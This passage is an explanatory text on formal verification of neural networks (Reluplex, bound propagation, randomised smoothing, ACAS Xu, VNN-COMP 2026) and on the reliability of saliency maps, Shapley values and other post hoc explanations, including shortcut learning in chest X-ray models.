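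f_stop(x) > f_k(x) for every x in S and every other class k.

Testing cannot establish this even for tiny changes. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values. If each may stay the same or move up or down by one brightness level, S contains about 10⁵⁸⁶³ images.

A program called a verifier looks for a counterexample, which is an input in S that violates the condition. It may find one, prove that none exists, or run out of time without doing either.

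### Exact search over ReLU networks

Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z. A unit is active if z is positive and inactive otherwise. Once the verifier fixes the state of every unit, the network reduces to a linear formula, and linear programming can determine whether a counterexample exists. But n units have 2ⁿ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. The verification problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

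*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reduced the number of cases by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. The algorithm starts with trial values that may violate some of the ReLU equations and repairs them one at a time. It splits a unit into an active and an inactive case only after repairing its equation five times. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle all the others. Reluplex solved each of eight simple test problems in at most 93 seconds. A commercial optimiser solved three of them within four hours, and the best general-purpose logic solvers solved two.

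### Bounds and branching

A faster approach is to calculate limits on the output. Interval bound propagation does this by passing a lower and an upper limit for each value through the network, layer by layer. The final interval contains every possible output, but it may also contain many impossible ones.

Suppose x lies in [0, 1], two units each compute ReLU(x), and the output is the first minus the second. The output is always 0. But each unit has the interval [0, 1], so the calculated output interval is [0 − 1, 1 − 0], or [−1, 1]. The intervals don't record that both units depend on the same x.

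Linear bound propagation retains some of this information by expressing the limits as linear functions of x. On [0, 1], ReLU(x) equals x, so the output is x − x = 0, which is exact. The bounds become loose again if x can be negative or positive. For x in [−1, 1],

αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2,

for any α between 0 and 1. The upper limit on the output is then (x + 1)/2 − αx. With α = 0 or α = 1 this can reach 1, no better than the interval method. With α = 1/2 it is 1/2 everywhere, and by symmetry the output lies in [−1/2, 1/2]. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, optimises such bounds throughout a network.

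Branch and bound can remove the remaining looseness by treating x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 as separate cases. Both units equal x in the first case and 0 in the second, so the output is always exactly 0. In a large network, the verifier keeps splitting the cases it cannot yet decide, and the number of cases can grow exponentially. If calculated correctly, loose bounds never lead to a false proof, but they can leave a true property unproved.

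### Randomised smoothing

The methods described so far use the network's internal structure and become slower as the network grows. Randomised smoothing needs only the network's outputs, but it certifies a modified classifier. The modified classifier makes many copies of each image, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the pixel values of each copy, runs the original network on all of them and outputs the most common class.

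Suppose the network outputs "stop" for a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than one half. The smoothed classifier then outputs "stop" for every image within a distance

R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The distance is Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values.

To see why, suppose someone changes the image by a distance d, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. In the worst case, a flat boundary at right angles to this movement separates the copies that the network classifies as "stop" from all others. The share of "stop" then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than R.

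With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this radius covers a change of about 2.7 brightness levels out of 255 in every value of a 64 by 64 colour image. It does not cover turning a single black pixel white, because that changes three colour values by 1 each, which is a distance of 1.73.

The guarantee is probabilistic because the developer cannot run the network on every possible noisy copy, and has to estimate p from a sample and use a lower confidence limit. By the zero-failure bound, the network must assign all 688 noisy copies in a sample to the same class to show that p is at least 0.99 with a 0.1 percent risk of error. At that risk, up to about one certificate in 1,000 may be false across many images. The radius grows slowly with sample size, and R is 1.9 when the network assigns 100,000 copies to the same class without exception.

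The car also has to run the smoothed classifier, which multiplies the computation for every frame. A vote over a finite sample can occasionally give the wrong result. More noise increases the radius for a given p, but it also hides more of the sign.

### ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that issues turn advisories. Its developers computed the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored the results in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. Researchers trained 45 neural networks as a possible replacement for the table, and together the networks need less than 3 megabytes.

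Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance and angle to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the lowest score determines the advisory. There is one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

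Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that these cannot rule out faults between the tested points. They checked ten properties with Reluplex.

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the "clear of conflict" score stays below a fixed limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out |
| 2. Similar situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated |
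| 3 and 4. Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | All proved |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | 1 | Violated |
| 6, 9 and 10. Consistent advisories in other specific regions | 1 each | All proved |

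The 35 violations of property 2 were acceptable because the property was too strict. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so an aircraft that is already turning may keep turning even when the intruder is far away. The violation of property 8 was a real defect, because the network's output for that input differed from the original table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

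Reluplex also proved that the advisory stayed the same within small distances of several chosen inputs. It could prove this for all inputs at once only on small networks, because that proof requires the verifier to compare two copies of the network and search a much larger input region.

Verifiers are now fast enough for networks of this size. The 2026 competition included the ten original properties, with the first four applied to all 45 networks, making 186 cases. Three verifiers solved all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per case, including those on which Reluplex had timed out. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47.

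These properties concern one advisory at a time. A network that alternated between "weak left" and "weak right" every second would satisfy properties 3 and 4, yet the aircraft would fly almost straight towards the intruder. Finding out whether the system prevents collisions requires analysing the closed loop, in which each advisory changes the aircraft's position and therefore the next input.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from collisions, which they defined as two aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid, which left a finite number of cases for the networks. For each group of collision states, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and checked whether the networks would have issued the advisory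 that led to those states. They repeated this step until no earlier state remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active.

The analysis assumed conditions that made the task easy for the system: the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed each advisory exactly and at once, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed. When the analysis found a path to a collision in the rounded system, the researchers refined the grid, and eventually they found collisions in the original system too. With tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed, they could guarantee that the rounded system was safe. The collisions occurred with the neural networks of an early prototype, not with the table that the networks were meant to replace. Many properties of these networks had already been proved.

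A verdict of "violated" also does not show how likely a violation is. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates lower and upper limits on that probability for a given distribution of inputs. On the ACAS Xu networks, its limits were mostly tighter than those of ProbStar, an earlier tool. Such limits are closer to what a functional profile needs, provided the engineer knows how often each input occurs in use.

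### Scale and solve rates in 2026

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track. In 2026 the competition grew to 11 teams and 24 sets, with 3,373 questions. α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 (94 percent), and the table shows some of its results.

| Task | Parameters | Input values | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
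|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advisories | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small ImageNet images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10 images, vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| German traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
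| ImageNet photographs, VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The difficulty depends on the allowed input changes and the network's operations as well as the number of parameters. VGG16 is about 2,000 times as large as the vision transformers, but some of its 18 questions allowed changes to only one pixel. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. However, Ladner and colleagues warn that this set may not reveal faulty verifiers, because its designers had removed most questions with known counterexamples.

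The solve rates do not measure the share of ordinary images that a verifier can certify. For CIFAR-100 and the transformers, the designers also removed questions where a basic method could already prove robustness. Frontier language models, with billions of parameters or more, are far larger than any network in the table.

The aircraft-parts task came from the manufacturer Collins Aerospace. Its networks use sensor readings to estimate how long a mechanical part will last. One kind of property limits how much the estimate may change when 2 to 16 readings vary by 5 to 40 percent. Another requires the estimate to move in the right direction when the readings shift. Seven verifiers answered all 62 questions. Engineers can write down such properties because each input is a measured quantity with a known meaning.

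The traffic-sign results are the least encouraging. The networks restrict most of their parameters to +1 or −1 so they can run on small computers, and the best of them classified 96 percent of German test signs correctly. The designers picked three random images for each of three networks and set five sizes of pixel change for each image, which made 45 cases. No verifier proved robustness in any of them, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36.

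### Pixel distance and fog

A set defined by pixel distance is a poor description of weather. In a simple fog model, each pixel becomes a mixture of its original value and a light grey:

x(t) = t × x₀ + (1 − t) × A.

Thin fog, with t = 0.9 and A at 80 percent of full brightness, raises a black pixel by about 20 brightness levels out of 255. Certificates for colour images usually cover changes of 1 to 8 levels, so this fog usually falls outside the certified set. A worn sign does too, because missing paint changes a few pixels by much more than 8 levels. The set also contains many patterns of faint noise that no weather produces.

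Increasing ε until the set includes fog makes the proof much harder, and training a network for a larger set lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give figures for CIFAR-10 networks trained to make certification easier. A network trained for changes of 2 levels classified 84 percent of the original images correctly and had certificates for 66 percent. With 8 levels, the figures fell to 57 and 35 percent. A set wide enough for dense fog would also include images on which nobody could read the sign, so no single answer would be correct for the whole set.

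Researchers have therefore tried to define input sets by physical changes. MetaRoom, one of the competition's tasks, covers small camera movements in front of indoor objects. Its designers used a dense three-dimensional scan to calculate the lowest and highest value of each pixel during the movement. α,β-CROWN proved robustness in 93 of 100 cases and found counterexamples in 6. But the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre (10⁻⁵ metres). If each certificate covered 10⁻⁵ metres on either side of a starting point, one metre of travel would require 50,000 certificates. Bounding each pixel separately also lets the pixels vary independently, which loses information in the same way as the intervals for ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), so some counterexamples may be images that no camera movement could produce.

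Another approach places an image generator in front of the network and verifies the two together. In one task, a generator applies a learned slant to handwritten digits, and six verifiers resolved all 72 cases and proved 64 of them. In another, a generator produces the camera view of an aircraft on a taxiway from its position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings, and passes that view to the steering controller. α,β-CROWN proved that the steering stayed within set limits of a simple linear model in 59 of 60 cases. Bounding these four inputs is much easier than bounding thousands of pixels, but the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it would not apply to wet concrete at night if the generator had never learned to draw it.

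None of the tasks Ladner and colleagues describe covers fog, rain or snow. For the fog model above, a verifier could treat t as the only input and try to prove that the sign reading stays correct from t = 1 to t = 0.5. The proof would apply only to uniform grey fog, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. Agnihotri and colleagues found that scores in synthetic fog poorly predicted scores in real fog.

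### From certified images to new ones

A detector's reading can be stable but wrong, so a verifier may be able to prove that the detector misreads a stop sign the same way under every small change to the image. Testers avoid mistaking stability for correctness by counting only images whose correct label they know. A car on the road has no such labels, so a certificate calculated during driving would show only that the current reading is stable.

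The certificates also cover only the neighbourhoods of the images the testers chose. A photograph from a new drive almost never lies within 8 brightness levels of one of those images at every pixel. The 66 percent is therefore an estimate from a sample, with the same statistical limits as ordinary accuracy.

Unfinished proofs add uncertainty. For the network with 66 percent certified accuracy, the verifier timed out on 6.6 percent of images even with 1,000 seconds for each, so the true figure could be almost 73 percent. A wider version had 60 percent certified accuracy and 14 percent timeouts, so it could be the more robust of the two.

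Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, conclude that existing methods do not deliver provable guarantees for such systems. They propose first using verification and testing to find and repair weaknesses, then making statistical claims about the finished model and extending those claims to the whole system. They want to limit the model's overall failure probability under the operational profile. In this approach, proof is one tool for improving the model, and the final claim again depends on representative data.

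### Properties that nobody can write down

For ACAS Xu, an engineer can express "near and approaching from the left" as limits on distance and angle. No comparable formula over pixel values describes all images that contain a stop sign. If one existed, developers could program it instead of training a detector. Bensalem and colleagues give the lack of such a formula as one of the two reasons for using machine learning. They note that a required error rate for an object detector is relatively easy to state, but such a rate applies to a population of images and cannot be checked on a single image.

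Rueß and Burton (2022) describe the wider problem in *Safe AI* as a gap between the intended and the specified function. Because developers cannot foresee every situation on an open road, a system can meet its specification and still behave dangerously. Pixel-distance properties avoid this difficulty because the correct answer for a slightly altered image is the same as for the original, which is partly why they are popular.

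Even simple properties can cause confusion. Katz and colleagues define property 2 as forbidding "clear of conflict" from being the worst option, but *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* describes it as forbidding "clear of conflict" from being the best. An engineer who cites a proof therefore has to check the exact formula as well as the result.

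### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Many proofs assume that a network calculates exactly with real numbers, but computers round. In common 32-bit arithmetic, (1 + 10⁸) − 10⁸ gives 0, while 1 + (10⁸ − 10⁸) gives 1. Two computers that add the same terms in a different order can therefore produce slightly different scores, which can change the output if two classes are almost tied. The verifier rounds too. Reluplex checked its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and corrected it when necessary, but Katz and colleagues state that this does not guarantee a valid proof.

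Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the stated limits, so one verifier could receive credit for proving a property while another received credit for claiming to disprove it. In 2026 the organisers required every counterexample to lie exactly within the input set and checked it with one fixed version of the software that runs the network. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may still give different results on another system. An engineer can reduce this risk by requiring the correct class to outscore the others by more than the largest possible rounding error, and by verifying the compressed network that will run in the car instead of the original.

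Verifiers also contain ordinary programming errors. Eight of the 13 tools in the main track gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. Their counts ranged from 1 for α,β-CROWN to 955 for Agate, an early version with a bug in its counterexample output. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second overall and gave no such answers.

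A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a safety argument would depend on the claim that no counterexample exists, which is much harder to check. Some test sets therefore include problems with known answers or deliberately hidden counterexamples. In the longer term, the organisers aim to require verifiers to output a proof that a separate program can check.

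## Explanations of single outputs

Engineers explain single outputs to find out what a model responded to. For example, a stop-sign detector may have learned to respond to roadside poles. It can pass every test on roads where the signs stand on poles, and a verifier may even prove that its outputs there are stable, but it then misses a stop sign mounted on a wall. Explaining its outputs on ordinary images can help engineers catch the mistake before an unusual image exposes it.

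An inherently interpretable model needs no separate explanation because a person can follow its calculation, which might be a short list of rules or a weighted sum of a few measurements. If a pump monitor's output is 0.02 times the temperature plus 0.3 times the vibration, an engineer can calculate that a ten-degree rise adds 0.2 to the output. No such formula is available for images, so developers usually train a network and apply an explanation method to it afterwards. Researchers call the result a post hoc explanation.

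A post hoc explanation is a separate calculation about the model and can be wrong. Its faithfulness is how accurately it describes what the model computes, and its plausibility is how sensible it looks to a person. If a detector responded to the pole of a stop sign, a heat map that outlines the sign is plausible but unfaithful, and will mislead the engineer. A faithful map would highlight the pole, which might look like a fault in the explanation method. The engineer can therefore judge a map's plausibility by looking at it, but not its faithfulness.

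### Gradients and baselines

Attribution methods score how much each part of an input contributed to an output. The simplest method uses the gradient. Let f be the detector's score for "stop" and xᵢ the value of pixel i. The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ measures how fast f changes when that pixel changes slightly. The gradients of all the pixels, displayed as an image, form a saliency map.

Gradients describe only very small changes. If the detector is so certain that f is nearly flat around the image, all the gradients are close to zero, although covering the sign would change the output completely. Integrated Gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image b, often entirely black, to the real image x:

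IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + t(x − b)) dt.

These scores add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness. They also depend on the baseline b. If b is an all-black image, xᵢ − bᵢ is zero for every black pixel in x, so the black digits on a speed-limit sign get a score of zero however much the detector relies on them.

### LIME and Shapley values

LIME needs only the model's outputs. It makes many altered copies of the input, for example with parts of the image greyed out, and runs the model on each. It then fits a weighted sum to the outputs, counting copies closer to the original more heavily, and uses the fitted coefficients as the scores.

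Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the n features of the input. Let N be the set of all features and v(S) the model's output when only the features in S are present. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is what feature i adds to the features already present. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The value is therefore the average contribution of the feature over every order of adding them.

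A trained network cannot run with a feature missing, so SHAP, the best-known method based on Shapley values, replaces the missing feature with values from other data, usually the training set. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so practical tools use only a sample of them.

### Two systems with the same scores

Suppose one system detects an obstacle only if its camera and its radar both respond, and another detects it if either responds. Each system outputs 1 for a detection and 0 otherwise.

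| Sensors responding | System that needs both | System that needs either |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Camera only | 0 | 1 |
| Radar only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

When both sensors respond, both systems detect the obstacle. In the system that needs both sensors, the camera adds 0 if it is added first and 1 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. In the system that needs only one, the camera adds 1 if it is added first and 0 if it is added second, so its value is also 0.5. The radar's value is 0.5 in both systems too.

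If fog blinds the camera, the first system fails and the second still works. The Shapley values are correct, but they average over combinations of sensors, so they don't show how each system performs with the one combination that matters in fog.

Integrated Gradients has the same problem. Let c and r be the strengths of the two sensors' responses, from 0 to 1, and let the first system compute c × r and the second c + r − c × r. From a baseline of zero, every sensor again scores 0.5. The plain gradient distinguishes the systems, because at full response it is 1 for each sensor in the first and 0 in the second. LIME can also distinguish them. If each missing sensor halves the weight of a copy, its coefficient for each sensor is 0.67 in the first system and 0.33 in the second.

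The engineer could also switch off one sensor at a time and look at the output. With two sensors, four runs give the output for every combination of on and off.

### Randomising the model

An explanation that describes a model should change when the model does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues devised two tests of this. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer starting from the output, and compared the saliency maps before and after. In the second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 percent of the labels. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

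Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which calculates a coarse heat map from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of plain gradients that discards negative gradients at each ReLU, produced almost the same map regardless of how many layers were randomised. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that requires no training. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), methods that failed these tests had done well on other measures of explanation quality.

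Integrated Gradients maps were misleading in a different way. The map for a photograph of a bird still showed the bird's outline after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network, so someone who looked only at the map could have mistaken it for an explanation of a working network. However, the correlation between the old and new scores had dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, because the signs of the scores had changed.

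Later work has partly confirmed these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that randomising a model's weights changes the saliency maps from every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends both tests to object detectors, which are closer to what a car uses.

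*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result of a sanity check depends on the images used. If a photograph contains one large object, a trained and an untrained network may both produce maps of that object. The paper's experiments therefore used images that combined several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed, so according to the paper these tests give no reason to prefer one over the other.

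Passing the weight randomisation test is also weak evidence that a map is faithful, although failing it can disqualify a method. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to an image network designed to be interpretable patch by patch. The maps changed when the weights did, and the paper takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. That conclusion is too strong, because a program that used the weights to seed a random picture would also pass.

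### Chest X-rays and hospital markers

Medical imaging has the best-documented cases of models that were right for the wrong reasons. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained a network on images from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2 percent showed pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health, where 1.2 percent did. The network's AUROC was 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

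Most of the higher figure came from the network telling the hospitals apart. Within Mount Sinai it scored only 0.805, and within the NIH 0.733. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave 0.861.

To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When the pneumonia rate was 5 percent at both, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.641 on those from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia, but the experiment is strong evidence that the network exploited the difference between hospitals.

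The heat maps in this study came from a network that Zech and colleagues had trained to identify the hospital, separate from their pneumonia network. It identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9 percent of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. The maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. But on average, 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 percent certainty, so removing the token would not have removed the shortcut. The maps also do not show that the pneumonia network used the shortcut.

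DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, applied explanations to a network that diagnosed COVID-19 from radiographs. Like several published projects, they took the images with COVID-19 from one collection and those without it from another, so any difference between the collections also predicted the diagnosis. The AUROC was 0.992 on new images from the same collections but 0.76 on images from elsewhere. With a second pair of collections, both from one region of Spain, it fell from 0.995 to 0.70.

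The saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted arrows, the edges of the image and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. DeGrave and colleagues checked the maps by swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative image. For comparison, they also swapped random patches of the same size. In the positive image, the negative image's marker cut the predicted odds of COVID-19 by a factor of about 280. At most about one in a thousand random swaps had as large an effect.

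The network still gave that image a probability of 98.8 percent after the swap, down from 99.995 percent. The marker influenced the output, but other features were enough to support the diagnosis. The researchers could not have learned this from the saliency map, because a bright spot does not show what the output would be without the highlighted feature.

Some shortcuts have no specific location in the image for an explanation to highlight. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) showed that overall contrast and sharpness, which depend on the X-ray equipment, can act as shortcuts in COVID-19 data. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell X-rays taken in the emergency department from those taken on wards without error. One reason was that the emergency images were stored with inverted colours, which Zech and colleagues noticed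 only when they looked through the images.

The choice of explanation method also affects what a reader finds. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Grad-CAM maps of correct diagnoses consistently highlighted clinically relevant areas, often in the lower lungs. The finer gradient maps highlighted similar areas, but also tubes, heart-monitor wires and annotations, which the paper describes only as possible shortcuts.

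### Looking for a shortcut nobody suspects

DeGrave and colleagues knew that a model could easily learn shortcuts from their data. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations help someone who does not know what to look for. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added an artificial cue to the training images of one class. The cue was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

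The researchers classed a model as flawed if adding the cue to other images caused the model to assign more than 85 percent of them to the class the cue marked, and as sound if it did so for fewer than 10 percent. They therefore knew what the models based their classifications on. They then scored how similar two saliency maps looked, on a scale where identical maps score 1 and unrelated pictures score well below 0.1.

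When the tag was present, maps from both the flawed and the sound models highlighted it. For the dog photographs, the flawed model's gradient maps had a similarity of 0.71 to an ideal map that marked only the tag, while those of the sound model, which ignored the tag, had a similarity of 0.76. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted therefore could not have concluded that the model used it.

For images without the tag, which an engineer might happen to inspect, the maps of flawed and sound models had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four attribution methods. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal the flaw. On their own scale, however, these scores mean weak similarity, so the maps did differ. But in practice an engineer rarely has a sound model to compare with, and a map of an image without the tag cannot highlight the tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*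 (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a measure comparable across all types of explanation and argues that some types may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They saw either no explanation or one of three kinds: saliency maps averaged over noisy copies of the image (SmoothGrad), scores for how much the output depended on named concepts (TCAV), or the training images with the most influence on the output. Some participants also received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

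| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the flawed model. TCAV scores only the concepts that someone has chosen to test, so it too depends on someone already suspecting the flaw. The median ratings support explanations slightly more than the paper's conclusion does. Without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the median rating of the flawed model from 4 to 3 and left the sound model at 4. But 3 is a neutral rating, which is unlikely to keep a flawed component out of a hospital or a car.

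### Why attributions can be no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that the two-sensor example is a case of a general problem. Their theorem covers complete and linear attribution methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Completeness here means the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline data. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

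With a single feature, completeness alone fixes the score:

score = f(x) − average of f over the baseline.

Suppose two models estimate a pump's risk of failure from its temperature. Both output 0.6 at the current temperature of 70 degrees, and both average 0.4 over the training data, so temperature gets a score of 0.2 in each, the output minus the average. Around 70 degrees, the first model's output rises with temperature and the second's falls, so the score doesn't show whether a hotter pump would get a higher or lower risk estimate. If the averages were 0.6, both scores would be zero, although a change in temperature would still change both outputs.

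Such pairs are easy to construct. Whatever a model does near 70 degrees, one can adjust its output elsewhere until the average has the desired value, and neural networks are flexible enough to represent the resulting function. When there are several features, linearity allows the same construction for each one.

The theorem concerns anyone who uses only the attribution to decide between two possible behaviours, such as whether the output depends on a feature or not. The sensitivity is the probability of detecting the dependence when it exists, and the specificity is the probability of reporting none when there is none. Taking the worst case over all models in question,

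specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

If the user detects 80 percent of real dependences, the guaranteed specificity is at most 20 percent. Someone who ignored the model and reported a dependence at random 80 percent of the time would do equally well.

The theorem undermines the common reading of scores near zero as evidence of no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that concluded from Shapley values close to zero that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the measured survival benefit. That conclusion may still be true, but the theorem shows that the scores did not establish it.

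Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, since training might produce networks regular enough to make a worst case over all possible networks irrelevant. They used five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten trained networks for each. They tested how well each explanation method could be used to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

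Each feature in the image result was a single pixel, which makes the result less damaging than it sounds. Single pixels rarely matter much to a classifier, and engineers usually want to know about a region, such as a side marker or a pole.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on enough altered inputs to answer it. Suppose the output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the input, and the engineer wants to find out whether changing one feature by up to δ can move the output by ε. With n random trials, the probability of detecting such an effect is at least

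1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ.

For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials have a 92 percent probability of detecting it. For ten features that may change together, a 90 percent probability requires about 20,000 trials. If L were 10, the same calculation would give about 200 trillion trials. Brute force therefore works only for a narrow question, such as whether the diagnosis changes if we replace a particular marker, which takes one run per image.

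### Early warning or false reassurance

DeGrave and colleagues want explanations to be required before machine learning is used clinically. They argue that testing at another hospital would not be enough, because a shortcut may work there too. If more men than women have the disease at both hospitals, a network that recognises a patient's sex from the X-ray will look accurate at both. Robustness tests on shifted data can show that accuracy falls, but not why, and they require data from the new condition. An explanation needs only ordinary images, which is an advantage when the condition that would break the shortcut is rare.

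The opposing view is that explanations make people more confident without helping them predict what the model will do. The experiments with hidden tags support this view, and so does a large user study that Adebayo and colleagues cite, in which attribution maps helped people no more than similar training images did.

Much of the disagreement disappears if one considers suspicious and clean maps separately. A suspicious map gives the engineer something to test, as the side markers did, and a false alarm wastes only the time the test takes. A clean map is much less informative. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 percent of models contain a shortcut, and that maps look suspicious for 30 percent of those models and 20 percent of sound ones. A clean map then lowers the probability of a shortcut only from 20 to 18 percent, which makes it weak evidence that a detector will work in snow.

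Even confirming that the detector relies on a shortcut does not give its probability of failure. If it responds to poles, the engineer still has to find out how often signs appear without poles and how often the detector fails on those signs.

### Explanations with a proof

One reply to the critics is to replace the score with a statement that a verifier can prove. The doctoral thesis *On the Role of Explainability and Uncertainty in Ensuring Safety* (Falconmore, 2022) develops "optimal robust explanations". Such an explanation is a sufficient set of features, meaning that as long as they stay fixed, no permitted change to the other features alters the output. The algorithm looks for the sufficient set that minimises a cost function, which in the simplest case is the number of features.

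The smallest sufficient set of sensors distinguishes the two obstacle detectors. If either sensor may fail, this set is the camera and the radar together for the detector that needs both, and just one of them for the detector that needs either. The engineer can therefore tell which detector still works if a sensor fails.

Falconmore's method also lets an engineer exclude a feature from the explanation. If no sufficient set exists without that feature, changing it alone can alter the output, which proves that the model depends on it. For example, the system that needs both sensors has no sufficient set without the camera. The same test would show whether a model depends on a hospital marker, provided the verifier finished.

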